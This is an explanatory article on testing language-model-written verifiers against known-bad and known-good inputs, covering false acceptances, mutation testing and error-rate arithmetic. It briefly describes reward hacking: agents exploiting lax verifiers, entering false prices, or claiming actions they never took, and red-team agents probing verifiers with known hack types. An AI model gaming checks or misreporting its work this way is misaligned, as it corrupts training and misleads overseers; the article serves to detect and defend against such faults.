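# Testing machine-written verifiers on known-bad inputs: what it catches, what it misses, and how it compares with proof checking

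## What is a machine-written verifier, and why test it before trusting it?

A verifier is a program that checks a proposed solution to a task and returns PASS or FAIL. Examples include a set of unit tests for a piece of code and a script that compares a numerical answer with an answer key. People used to write nearly all verifiers by hand, but AI developers now give much of that work to language models because they want verifiers for far more tasks than people have time to cover. A machine-written verifier is one that a language model or an agent wrote, without a person writing it line by line. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools such as a command line.

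These programs contain mistakes, which matter because other AI systems learn from the verdicts. One common safeguard is falsification testing. Before anyone relies on a new verifier, its developers check whether it rejects known-bad inputs, which are solutions they have already labelled wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates verifiers automatically, includes a small version of this test. If a new verifier passes something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state of the task, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

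### Verdicts and errors

A verifier judges a candidate, *x*, which may be a number, a program, a formal proof or the record of what an agent did in a customer's account. Its verdict, V(x), is 1 for PASS and 0 for FAIL. The verdict the task's designer intended, r*(x), is 1 if *x* meets the requirements and 0 if it does not. The star follows *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, which separates the reward a designer intends from the reward a verifier emits.

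A verifier can then go wrong in two ways. A false acceptance (a false positive, in statistics) is a wrong candidate that passes, with V(x) = 1 and r*(x) = 0. A false rejection (a false negative) is a correct candidate that fails, with V(x) = 0 and r*(x) = 1. The false-acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that fail.

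A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong candidate and complete if it never rejects a right one. Neither property is enough by itself to make a verifier useful. A program that returns FAIL on everything is sound, and it would pass any test made only of known-bad inputs, so testers also need known-good inputs. Useful verifiers often have only one of the two properties. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in the language Rust, is sound relative to the written specification but incomplete. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on Verus's verdicts and chose a method that learns only from accepted programs, because penalising rejected ones could punish the model for correct code.

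Testers can't look up r*(x) directly, so they rely on an oracle, which is whatever decides the correct verdict or output for a test. The intended verdict also depends on what the designer wants the verifier to check. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a model that reaches a correct final answer through flawed steps. Accepting that answer is right if the designer wants correct answers, but it is a false acceptance if the designer wants valid reasoning.

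### Where models write the verifiers

The largest use is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. In one widely used method, the model samples a group of answers and the verifier scores each 1 or 0. Each answer's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight passes, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and the other seven get about −0.4 each. If the verifier passed a wrong answer, training makes that answer more likely and any correct answers among the other seven less likely.

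*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes this use at scale. An agent invents a task and writes a solution function and a verification function in Python. If the solution fails verification, the agent changes either function until the two agree. DeepSeek then kept only the tasks on which its model succeeded at least once in a hundred attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. A hundred attempts at each of those tasks requires about 440,000 verdicts before training begins.

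That filter removes a verifier that rejects everything but keeps one that accepts too much, because a lax verifier makes success easy. Agreement between the agent's two functions is also weak evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes tasks whose reference solution and verifier derived the answer in the same way and shared a mistake, so the verifier accepted the reference solution and rejected every correct answer. Such matching bugs were the leading cause of tasks that falsely appeared unsolvable.

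Other groups also use machine-written verifiers. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model writes both the generator for each family of reasoning puzzles and the program that marks the answers. The verifiers in *Agent World Model* (2026) are Python functions that compare a database before and after an agent acts on it. *Agent-World* (2026) covers 1,978 environments and has a model write a checking script for its programming-style tasks.

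Verifiers also filter synthetic training data, the text and code that models produce for other models to learn from. The quality of the filtered data depends on the mix of candidates as much as on the verifier's error rates. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are right, a verifier that accepts half of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones will pass 50 right candidates and 45 wrong ones, so nearly half of the "verified" data is wrong. The third use is an agent's check on its own work during a task. A faulty check can lead the agent to stop at a wrong answer or rework a correct one.

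In all three uses, a single fault in the verifier causes repeated errors. Some studies of unreliable rewards model verifier error as a random flip of the verdict, drawn independently on each attempt, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) objects that the natural false acceptances of test suites are persistent and task-specific. If a verifier errs at random one time in ten, a wrong answer submitted a hundred times passes about ten times. If the verifier is a deterministic program that mistakenly accepts a particular wrong answer, that answer passes all hundred times. The fault is an exploitable error when a model can learn or find what triggers the false acceptance.

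Verifiers written by people have this problem too. Zhang and colleagues recount the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair bugs in real software and the projects' tests check the repairs. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks in total. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks selected from the remainder still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

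### Why writing a verifier differs from solving the task

A solver needs only one valid answer, but a verifier must accept every valid answer and reject the rest, including answers that its author never thought of. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *VerifierBench* that a verifier's author therefore has to separate what the task requires from what may vary between good solutions. For example, a randomly generated Sudoku puzzle may have many solutions, so the verifier in *RLVE* (2025), a collection of training environments, checks the grid against the rules of the game instead of comparing it with a stored solution.

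DeepSeek's own example of a generated task shows how quickly this gets harder. A traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, attractions or restaurants. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser for a hotel in the 500–800 yuan range. A hotel at exactly 800 yuan falls under both rules. A solver can avoid this ambiguity by booking a different hotel, but the verifier's author has to resolve it because a candidate itinerary may include that hotel. A verifier that omits the rule for hotels at 800 yuan or more will still give correct verdicts on every itinerary with a cheaper hotel, so testing only those itineraries won't reveal the omission.

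Zhang and colleagues add some difficulties particular to agents. A verifier judges an attempt by the evidence it leaves behind, which may differ from what the verifier's author saw while writing. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so the verifier has to check the database. The task text may also omit policy requirements, such as asking for confirmation before a refund and reporting afterwards. Finally, a programmer normally finds mistakes by running the program on real cases, but when a model writes a verifier, the attempts to be judged do not exist yet.

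Yin and colleagues asked 19 current models to write verifiers for 222 tasks and ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden candidates with known labels. Depending on the model, the verifiers passed between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid candidates and failed between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones (crashes and missing verdicts counted as misses). False rejection was the more common fault for every model. Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern, but the two papers share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, none of the 19 models wrote verifiers that caught every invalid candidate, and even a rare false acceptance is serious where a model can learn to repeat it.

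### A verifier for sorting

False acceptances can occur even in a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers in ascending order. A model writes a verifier that checks that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. For the input [3,1,2], a tester tries two known-bad outputs: the unchanged input and the partly sorted [2,1,3]. The verifier rejects both, so it looks sound. But it also accepts [1,2,2], which has lost the 3 and gained a second 2, and the empty list, which has no neighbouring numbers to compare.

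| Candidate for the input [3,1,2] | Ascends? | Rearranges the input? | V(x) | r*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| [3,1,2] | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| [2,1,3] | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,2] | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| empty list | yes | no | 1 | 0 |

The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Textbook treatments include both conditions. *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of how programmers prove loops correct, requires the result to be sorted and to be a permutation of the original, with each element occurring the same number of times. If the model repaired its verifier by checking only that the input and output contain the same set of values, [1,1,2,3] would still pass, because that check ignores how often each value occurs.

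More tests of the same sort would not have helped. The input [3,1,2] has six orderings, five of them wrong, and the faulty verifier rejects all five. The same holds for a list of any length, because a rearrangement of the input is correct exactly when it is in ascending order. A tester who thinks of sorting errors as numbers in the wrong order could therefore run a million known-bad outputs without finding the fault. Testing every list of three numbers drawn from 1, 2 and 3 would reveal it. The verifier accepts the ten of these 27 lists that are in ascending order, repeats allowed, but only [1,2,3] is correct, so it wrongly accepts nine of the 26 wrong lists.

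This omission is easy to make. Wilf and colleagues illustrate formal verification with a sorting program, and their caption gives its postcondition (what must hold when the program finishes) only as the vector being sorted. An empty vector would satisfy that wording. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a sample of formal specifications that a model had translated from one language to another and found a few that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, while others came from human-written specifications that had never fully captured the plain-language description.

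A similar gap exists when the candidate is a sorting program and the verifier is a list of tests. Wilf and colleagues show a typical suite with three tests: [1,2,3] must come back unchanged, the empty list must come back empty, and [3,2,2,1] must become [1,2,2,3]. A program that stores those three answers and returns the empty list for every other input passes the suite but cannot sort. One can write such a program against any finite suite, as long as the task allows inputs outside it, so passing a finite suite is an unsound criterion of correctness. Longer suites catch more wrong programs, but the argument still applies to the extended version of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, which has roughly a hundred tests per task instead of the original three. Wrong programs also pass in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training code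 models, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

Test suites, answer keys with errors in them and another model's judgements are all weak oracles, meaning that on some inputs they can give a wrong verdict or none. A strong oracle gives the right verdict on every candidate within its scope. The two-part sorting condition does this for lists, and a proof kernel, the small program that checks each step of a formal proof, is meant to do it for the statement it receives. Even a strong oracle's verdicts are right only relative to the specification it checks against, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) notes that a mistake in the specification passes every check on the finished work.

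## How is a verifier tested against known-bad inputs?

In falsification testing, developers collect known-good and known-bad candidates, x₁ to xₙ, and give each a label yᵢ, which is 1 if the candidate is good and 0 if it is bad. The verifier V passes the test if V(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every candidate.

### The procedure

Projects differ in how many of these steps they carry out, but a full version runs as follows.

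1. A model drafts the verifier from the task's instructions and environment.
2. The testers assemble right and wrong candidates and label each one from the task's requirements.
3. They run the verifier on every candidate, starting from the same clean state each time, and repeat the runs to see whether any verdict changes.
4. They compare each verdict with its label. A crash or a timeout counts as a missing verdict, even for a wrong candidate.
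5. They investigate every mismatch. If the verifier is at fault, they repair it and return to step 3, or discard it. If the label is at fault, they correct the label.
6. They freeze the verifier and the inputs, and record which version of each produced the final verdicts.
7. They admit the verifier to training, data filtering or evaluation.

Testers must label the inputs before running the verifier. A tester who has already seen the verdict may simply agree with it, and the comparison in step 4 would then show nothing. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, task authors label the flawed and alternative submissions in advance, and a second annotator reviews the labels without relying on the verifier's output. When the two disagree, the team reviews the task's specification and reruns the affected checks.

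A mismatch in step 5 can mean that either the verifier or the label is wrong. For example, Zhang and colleagues create wrong candidates for software repair by dropping one added line from a correct patch. If that line was only a comment, the shortened patch still works and the FAIL label is a mistake. So when they screen the official verifiers of existing benchmarks, they judge by hand every candidate whose verdict contradicts its label.

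A change that fixes one verdict can break another, so a repaired verifier has to be tested too. When Veritas has an agent rewrite a faulty verifier, the new version replaces the old one only if it passes the initial check.

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, use a shorter procedure with no repair. A model invents a task and writes its instruction, a verification function, an example solution and three failure cases. A program then runs the function and keeps the task only if the solution passes and all three failure cases are rejected. This takes little enough computation to apply to every generated task, but the same model writes both the verifier and its test, so the two can share a mistake, as in *K2-Horizon*.

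### Sources of known-bad inputs

The easiest known-bad input to produce is the task's starting state, before any work is done. *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents in the business software Odoo, ran the verifiers for 300 tasks on their starting states, and all 300 gave zero reward. This check catches tasks that start out solved and rules that accept missing work. Similarly, EngiWorld ran its verifiers on 21 empty deliveries and 21 reports that stated performance figures without supplying the design files, and the verifiers rejected all 42.

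Zhang and colleagues make partial solutions by cutting a correct attempt short. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, they remove the last action that changes the database. For command-line tasks, they stop the reference script before it finishes. These inputs test whether the verifier checks the later steps of a task as well as the earlier ones.

A near miss looks finished but has one consequential detail wrong. Zhang and colleagues produce some by corrupting a single output file in an otherwise correct final state. In the sorting example, [1,2,2] is a near miss for the input [3,1,2], and a verifier has good reason to reject it only if it checks the values. The output [2,1,1] is worse because it is missing the 3 and is also out of order, but it is a weaker test. The faulty verifier rejects it for its order, so the test doesn't reveal that the verifier never compares the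 values with the input.

Testers can also generate near misses in bulk with a program that makes a single small edit to a correct solution, such as deleting a statement or changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". Each result is called a single-fault mutant. Mutants take little effort to make, but their labels as bad inputs are less certain than those of hand-made errors, because some edits don't change the solution's behaviour.

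Wrong answers recorded from models' real attempts may contain mistakes that no tester would think of. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a project in which one model wrote a separate verifier for each mathematical statement. The researchers abandoned a hand-made set of unit tests and sampled 177 answers from the models they were training, of which the verifiers had accepted 101 and rejected 76. One author with graduate-level mathematical training then judged the answers independently. Sampling both groups can reveal wrong answers that were accepted and correct answers that were rejected. This method requires human labour because recorded answers have no labels, whereas a tester who deliberately breaks a correct solution usually knows what the label should be.

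The last source of known-bad inputs is deliberate attack. One of Anchor's purchasing tasks rewards low spending, and the agent can edit the price field on an order. A verifier that read the price from that field would reward the agent for entering a falsely low price. Anchor's verifier instead multiplies the quantity by the supplier's price for that tier, and separately checks that the entered price matches the supplier's. An order with a false price is therefore a useful known-bad input.

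Some developers automate the search for attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that received a full list of known types of reward hack and tried them against each task's verifier. The developers removed every task on which the agent succeeded. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or running the verifier on many automatically generated inputs. It also recommends comparing a permissive version of the verifier with a stricter one and inspecting the candidates that only one of them accepts.

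Large test sets combine several of these sources. The 3,427 wrong candidates in VerifierBench consist of 222 unfinished starting outcomes, 999 partial solutions, 907 near misses, 798 attacks and 501 regressions (solutions that introduce an additional failure or side effect).

### Why known-good inputs are needed too

A verifier that always returns FAIL would be right about all 3,427 of those candidates, but a single correct solution would expose it. A verifier that accepts only that solution would pass both tests and still be useless. The table shows which kinds of input expose three useless verifiers.

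| Verifier | Reference solution | Other correct solutions | Known-bad inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns FAIL | wrong verdict | wrong verdict | right verdict |
| Always returns PASS | right verdict | right verdict | wrong verdict |
| Accepts only the reference solution | right verdict | wrong verdict | right verdict |

Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a verifier for the same retail exchange in each of two agent frameworks. Both verifiers rejected all eight wrong candidates, so testing on known-bad inputs alone would not distinguish them. However, one accepted all nine correct candidates and the other accepted none. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, verifiers that rejected every candidate for their task accounted for at least 87.9% of each model's false rejections.

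VerifierBench includes 1,344 variants of its reference solutions to expose verifiers that reject correct solutions for differing from the reference. Of these, 840 change only formatting or other irrelevant details, and 504 reach the goal by a different implementation or sequence of actions. EngiWorld used a similar test for tasks that allow a choice of engineering program, and its verifiers accepted all 40 alternative solutions.

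Testing a verifier only on correct solutions doesn't show whether it rejects wrong ones. In *ComBench*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write verifiers for olympiad problems that ask for an explicit mathematical object, such as a colouring or a graph. Their executable test requires each verifier to accept a reference object. A verifier that accepted everything would pass this test, so they rely on a model-assisted review of the code and a final human inspection to catch lax verifiers.

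The smallest test that rules out both a verifier that accepts everything and one that rejects everything uses one bad input and one good one. SWE-bench-style datasets apply this by requiring the tests for the repaired behaviour to fail on the code before the developers' fix and pass on the code after it. A second group of tests passes both before and after the fix, to catch repairs that break working features. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, writes the same rule as R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1, where R is the verifier, E₀ is the starting state and E* is a state in which the task is complete.

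The rule specifies only two verdicts, so many faulty verifiers satisfy it. Suppose a bug makes a program crash on empty files and on very long ones. A test that tries only an empty file will fail before the fix and pass after it, but it will also pass a patch that repairs only the empty-file crash. A test that demands the exact wording of the developers' new error message satisfies the rule too, but it rejects correct repairs that use different wording. A test can even fail before the fix just because it calls a function that the fix introduces. UI-Mate therefore treats the rule as a check of internal consistency and uses a separate stage to stress-test and repair the verifiers.

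### Two uses of mutation

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described mutation testing in a 1978 article on choosing test data for programs. A tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The changed copies are called mutants, and a mutant is "killed" if the tests fail on it. If a mutant survives, either the change had no effect or the tests missed a fault. The method assumes that tests that catch small faults will also catch most larger ones.

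Mutating a correct candidate produces known-bad inputs for testing the verifier. The verifier can also be mutated to test the set of inputs, since a good set should contain at least one candidate on which the original and altered verifiers disagree.

A correct verifier for the sorting task checks that the output is in ascending order and that it rearranges the input. Suppose the test set is [1,2,3], [3,1,2] and [2,1,3]. If a tester deletes the check for ascending order, the last two candidates change from FAIL to PASS, so the set detects that mutation. If the tester deletes the check for rearrangement, no verdict changes, because all three candidates are rearrangements of the input. Adding [1,2,2] fixes this, since the complete verifier rejects it and the weakened one accepts it.

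However, mutating a verifier by deleting its checks cannot reveal that a check is missing. The faulty verifier from the sorting example checks only for ascending order. Deleting that check changes two verdicts, so the original three inputs detect the mutation and appear adequate. Mutating the candidate can reveal that the verifier also needs a rearrangement check.

In *How Verified is My Code?* (2015), Groce, Ahmed and colleagues used mutated candidates to find the same omission in a formal verification. They used CBMC, a tool that checks every possible run of a C program up to a chosen size limit. The user supplies a harness, which acts as the verifier by defining the allowed inputs and the conditions the program must meet. Their harness for a quicksort program checked that the output was in ascending order. CBMC reported success, and the researchers wanted to know what it had verified.

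They generated 81 mutants of the quicksort program and ran the harness on each. Six did not compile. With lists of one number, the harness killed only four mutants and 71 survived, as expected, since a list of one number is always sorted. Raising the limit to two numbers left 26 survivors, and raising it to three left eight.

Groce and colleagues then examined the eight. Two replaced the constant in an endless loop with another that had the same effect. Five changed a comparison in a way that seemed likely to be harmless. The last deleted the middle step of a swap, so the program overwrote one number with a copy of another. The researchers used CBMC to produce a run that executed this altered code and still satisfied the harness. In that run the program returned three numbers in ascending order, but the smallest number was missing and another appeared twice. The harness did not catch the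 error because it never checked that the output was a rearrangement of the input.

They repaired the harness by picking an arbitrary value and requiring it to occur equally often in the input and the output. CBMC tries every possible value, so this fully checks that the output is a rearrangement of the input. The new harness killed the surviving mutant.

They next mutated the repaired harness. Of its 61 mutants, two did not compile and 40 rejected the correct quicksort program. Ten more killed fewer faulty programs than the repaired harness did, and nine killed just as many. One of the ten lacked the line that updates the previous number as the harness moves along the list. It could not detect an output whose first number was right and whose later numbers were out of order, yet it killed only four fewer faulty programs than the repaired harness. Because a serious gap in a harness can lower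 its overall score only slightly, Groce and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the surviving programs individually.

They call the approach falsification-driven verification, after Karl Popper's view that a good scientific theory rules things out. Likewise, a harness should rule out faulty programs. Groce, Ahmed and colleagues extend the method to automated testing in *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, a longer version of the paper. There, the tester chooses a time budget instead of a size limit, and the result is a probability because random tests that miss a fault in one minute may find it in an hour.

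### Verifier4Verifier

Yin and colleagues built a fuller audit, Verifier4Verifier, to decide which existing verifiers they could trust as references for VerifierBench. The audit applies six checks to each verifier and its test cases.

1. Replay runs the verifier on every candidate and compares the verdict with the label.
2. Repeatability runs it again on the same candidate from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
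3. Provenance links each recorded verdict to the exact candidate and version of the verifier that produced it.
4. Input-label consistency looks for candidates that give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels. No verifier could judge both correctly.
5. Trivial baselines confirm that the test cases would expose the three useless verifiers in the table above.
6. Mutation alters one check in the verifier. At least one candidate must then receive a different verdict.

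Yin and colleagues settle any disagreement in the replay by going back to the task's requirements. They warn that agreement does not prove that the label is correct.

They began with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and excluded 45, about one in six, because the original materials had confirmed defects. The excluded tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The other eight came from BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, and from SWE-bench Verified.

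| Benchmark | Tasks excluded | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 35 | The program that reads test output counted skipped tests as passes |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | A browser that crashed or timed out counted as a successful check |
| Terminal-Bench | 1 | Repeated runs on the same candidate gave opposite verdicts |
| BFCL | 5 | The answer key conflicted with the task's rules on default arguments |
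| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | The parser misread test output, and an empty test report earned full credit |

The 35 exclusions trace back to a fault in the parser, which counted skipped tests and expected failures as passes. Test frameworks can skip a test, for instance when a component it needs is missing, and a skipped test provides no evidence about the candidate. Yin and colleagues found the fault's effect in recorded output for 190 candidates. The individual tests may have been sensible, but the parser's mistake made the final verdict unreliable. Testers therefore need to run the whole verifier, including its parsers and scoring code, not just its individual checks.

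In the similar empty-report defect, the verifier scored a candidate by the share of tests that passed and gave full credit when there were no tests to count. An untouched repository could therefore pass. Running the verifier on one, the easiest known-bad input to produce, is supposed to catch this fault.

For the mutation check, Yin and colleagues defined a set of verifier edits by hand for each benchmark. Some edits removed a required check, some replaced a condition with automatic acceptance, and others changed how the verifier handled test results. BFCL had nine edits for each of its 45 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified had five for each of 47. Across the 222 tasks that remained, there were 1,410 configurations, each pairing one task with one edit. A configuration counted as detected only if the original and altered verifiers both returned valid verdicts on the same candidate and those verdicts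 differed, so a crash did not count.

Yin and colleagues report that the test cases detected all 1,410. Every retained task had to pass this check, so the perfect result is not an independent measure of quality. For 87 of the function-calling configurations, a second check also rejected the candidate and masked the effect of the edit, as happens with [2,1,1] in the sorting example. Yin and colleagues altered the second check in both versions so that the first could change the result. This shows that the inputs can exercise the first check, but only when the second doesn't mask its effect.

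### Altered reference actions

A tester can also start from a correct sequence of actions and alter it in ways that should or should not change the verifier's verdict. *ARE* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, used this method on a verifier for agents that operate a simulated phone. The verifier compares the agent's actions that changed something, such as sending a message, with a reference list written by human annotators. It requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge whether a message's wording is equivalent to the reference. It also checks the timing and order of the actions.

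The researchers altered the reference actions, knowing whether each altered sequence was still valid, and checked that the verifier's verdict agreed. For example, if actions A and B both depend only on C, then the orders C-A-B and C-B-A are correct, but A-C-B is wrong. One reference solution can therefore provide both known-good and known-bad inputs. The researchers note that these tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what agents really do.

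For that reason they also labelled 450 real attempts by hand and compared their verifier with a simpler one, in which a language model read all the actions and criteria and gave a verdict. Both verifiers used Llama 3.3 70B. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the verifier accepted.

| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
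|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The three figures in each row together imply that about 150 of the 450 attempts succeeded. The language model alone must then have accepted roughly a third of the 300 or so failures, while the ARE verifier accepted one or two. Most of the ARE verifier's errors were false rejections, about seven or eight of them. The result depends on each scenario having only one correct set of changes, as intended. If a task left the choice of messaging app open, the verifier would reject an agent that sent the right message through a different app from the one in the reference.

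### Invalid mathematical constructions

Labels are firmer in mathematics, where they can follow directly from a definition. In *The Endless Exam*, Zhang (2026) asks models to construct objects such as graphs, codes and sets of points that satisfy exact conditions. One family of problems requires sets with no three distinct points x, y and z such that x + z = 2y. A tester can make a known-bad input by taking a valid set and adding a point that completes such a triple.

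Some invalid constructions in these tests contained forbidden patterns of this kind or duplicate elements, or had the wrong dimensions or data types. Others had an overstated size or an invalid certificate. A certificate is a compact piece of evidence that lets the verifier check an object too large to list in full. For arrangements of points on a sphere, the tests also covered angles exactly at the permitted limit, where a rounding error could reverse the verdict. The verifiers rejected every invalid case and accepted all 69 reference constructions.

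For two families of codes, Zhang also compared the verifiers' decisions on small instances with exhaustive checks of the defining conditions, and the results agreed. A second verifier, with its own implementation of the mathematical checks, agreed with the first on every reference construction and on every model answer that the first had accepted. It did not check the answers that the first had rejected, so this comparison could reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. The two verifiers also share the code that extracts answers and expands compact descriptions, so a bug there could cause errors in both.

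## What does passing such a test show?

The verifiers in Zhang's tests rejected every invalid construction. This result is consistent with soundness but does not establish it, because a sound verifier must reject every wrong candidate, including those nobody has tried. A single wrong candidate that passes would show that a verifier is unsound, however many others it had rejected.

In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) apply the same definition to test oracles, meaning anything that decides whether a program passed a test. They observe that oracles are rarely sound in practice. A common reason is that an oracle checks only some of the program's outputs or stored data and misses any fault in the rest. For example, a verifier that checks an agent's changes to a database but not its messages will accept an agent that makes the right booking and then tells the customer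 the wrong date.

Testing can prove soundness if the testers try every candidate the task allows. They can do this with the 27 lists of three numbers in the sorting example, but most tasks allow far too many candidates, so testers have to choose which ones to try.

### Limits on choosing test inputs

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a finite set of test inputs can show that a program is correct if the rule for choosing them is both reliable and valid. An example of a rule is "run every line of the program at least once". A rule is reliable if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the rule exposes it. If a rule has both properties, passing a single test set proves the program correct, because an error would make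 the program fail some test set and therefore all of them.

In practice, the tester has to show that the rule is reliable for the program being tested. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which running every statement, or even every path through the program, was not enough. The faulty sorting verifier, which checks only for ascending order, is another example. The candidates [1,2,3] and [3,1,2] together run every line of it, so a tester who aims only to run every line has no reason to try [1,2,2], which the verifier lacks the check to reject.

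William Howden proved in 1976 that no general procedure can produce, for every program, a finite list of inputs that is certain to expose an error if there is one. Such a list always exists, because one input that exposes the fault is enough for a faulty program, and any list will do for a correct one. But to choose the list, the tester would already need to know whether the program is faulty.

Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe testing as a way to gather evidence that two programs are equivalent, an idea they connect to 1982 work by Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin. For a verifier, the two programs are V and an ideal verifier that always returns r*(x). No procedure can take any two programs and produce a finite list of inputs that is guaranteed to reveal a difference if they are not equivalent. Running both programs on that list would settle whether they are equivalent, and a basic result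 in computer science shows that no procedure can do this for all pairs of programs.

These limits apply to programs in general, but a tester who knows more about a program can do better. If the tester knows that a program computes a polynomial of degree three or less, its exact outputs on four different inputs determine the polynomial. The guarantee depends on that knowledge as well as on the test.

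### How many faulty verifiers get through

A developer who screens verifiers in bulk may accept that no test is perfect and ask what share of the verifiers that pass are faulty. The answer depends partly on how many were faulty before the test. Let f be the share of drafts that are faulty, d the share of faulty drafts that the test stops, and g the share of good drafts that it passes. The faulty share of the admitted verifiers is then

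f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)g].

Suppose that 30% of draft verifiers are faulty and that the test rejects 90% of faulty drafts and passes 95% of good ones. Of 1,000 drafts, 300 are faulty, and 30 of those pass. Of the 700 good drafts, 665 pass. So 30 of the 695 verifiers that pass, or 4.3%, are faulty. If the test rejects only 60% of faulty drafts, 120 of them pass and the faulty share rises to 15.3%.

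The table gives the number of faulty verifiers among 10,000 admitted ones, with g fixed at 95%.

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Test stops 90% of faulty drafts | Test stops 60% of faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 116 | 447 |
| 30% | 432 | 1,529 |
| 60% | 1,364 | 3,871 |

Without a test, 10,000 verifiers from the middle row would include about 3,000 faulty ones, so even the weaker test cuts the number of faulty verifiers roughly in half. But the developer does not know which 432 or 1,529 are faulty. If a model attempts each task a hundred times, as in DeepSeek's filtering step, 432 faulty verifiers produce 43,200 verdicts. Many of those verdicts may be right, but none can be trusted without a further check.

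The 30% is only an illustration. Yin and colleagues drew their tasks from published benchmarks and excluded about one in six for confirmed defects. A developer can estimate d by planting faults in good verifiers and counting how many the test catches, but this measures the test only on faults that someone thought to plant. Closely inspecting a random sample of admitted verifiers is more direct. In a sample of 100, an inspector who missed nothing would find about four faulty verifiers if the true share were 4.3% and about 15 if it were 15.3%.

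Adding a second test helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. If the second test also stops 90% of faulty drafts, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first, the faulty share falls from 4.3% to about 0.5%. If both tests miss the same faults, the 30 faulty verifiers that passed the first will also pass the second.

### What 60 rejections show

A similar calculation gives an upper limit on a single verifier's false-acceptance rate, p, which is how often it accepts wrong candidates. If testers draw 60 known-bad inputs independently, the chance that the verifier rejects all of them is (1 − p)^60. If it does reject all 60, the 95% upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%, because a verifier with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so.

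For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of inputs. A tester needs 299 rejections in a row to bring it down to 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Sixty inputs are a weak test for rare faults, because a verifier that accepts one wrong candidate in a hundred will still reject all 60 about 55% of the time.

The 4.9% limit holds only for inputs drawn the same way as those 60. If all 60 are wrong orderings of a list, the faulty sorting verifier rejects them all, and the limit is correct for wrong orderings. But the verifier accepts nine of the 26 wrong lists (35%) in the three-number example, so ten random draws from those lists would expose the fault about 99% of the time.

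Staats and colleagues give an example in which one test is more useful than a hundred others. A program should output, at each step, the number it received at the step before, but a fault makes it double that number. The first output is always 0, which is correct. If there are 100 possible inputs, a tester can try each of them for one step and find nothing wrong with the output. A two-step test with randomly chosen inputs finds the fault 99% of the time, missing it only when the first input is 0.

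The inputs must also be independent. If the 60 are ten groups of six near-copies, and the verifier always treats the members of a group alike, the tester has ten independent results instead of 60. The upper limit then rises from 4.9% to 26%. Training a solver against the verifier also means that the original sample no longer represents the inputs the verifier receives, since, as Wilf and colleagues warn, a solver can exploit an imperfect verifier.

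### Repairing a verifier until it passes

The 4.9% limit assumes that the developers finished the verifier before the testers drew the inputs. If the developers keep changing it until it passes, a clean record is much weaker evidence that it rarely accepts wrong candidates. A draft that accepts 5% of wrong candidates has a 4.6% chance of rejecting all 60 inputs. If a model writes 20 such drafts, each with different faults, there is a 61% chance that at least one passes. The developers would then keep the first draft that passed, though it still accepts 5% of wrong candidates, like the others.

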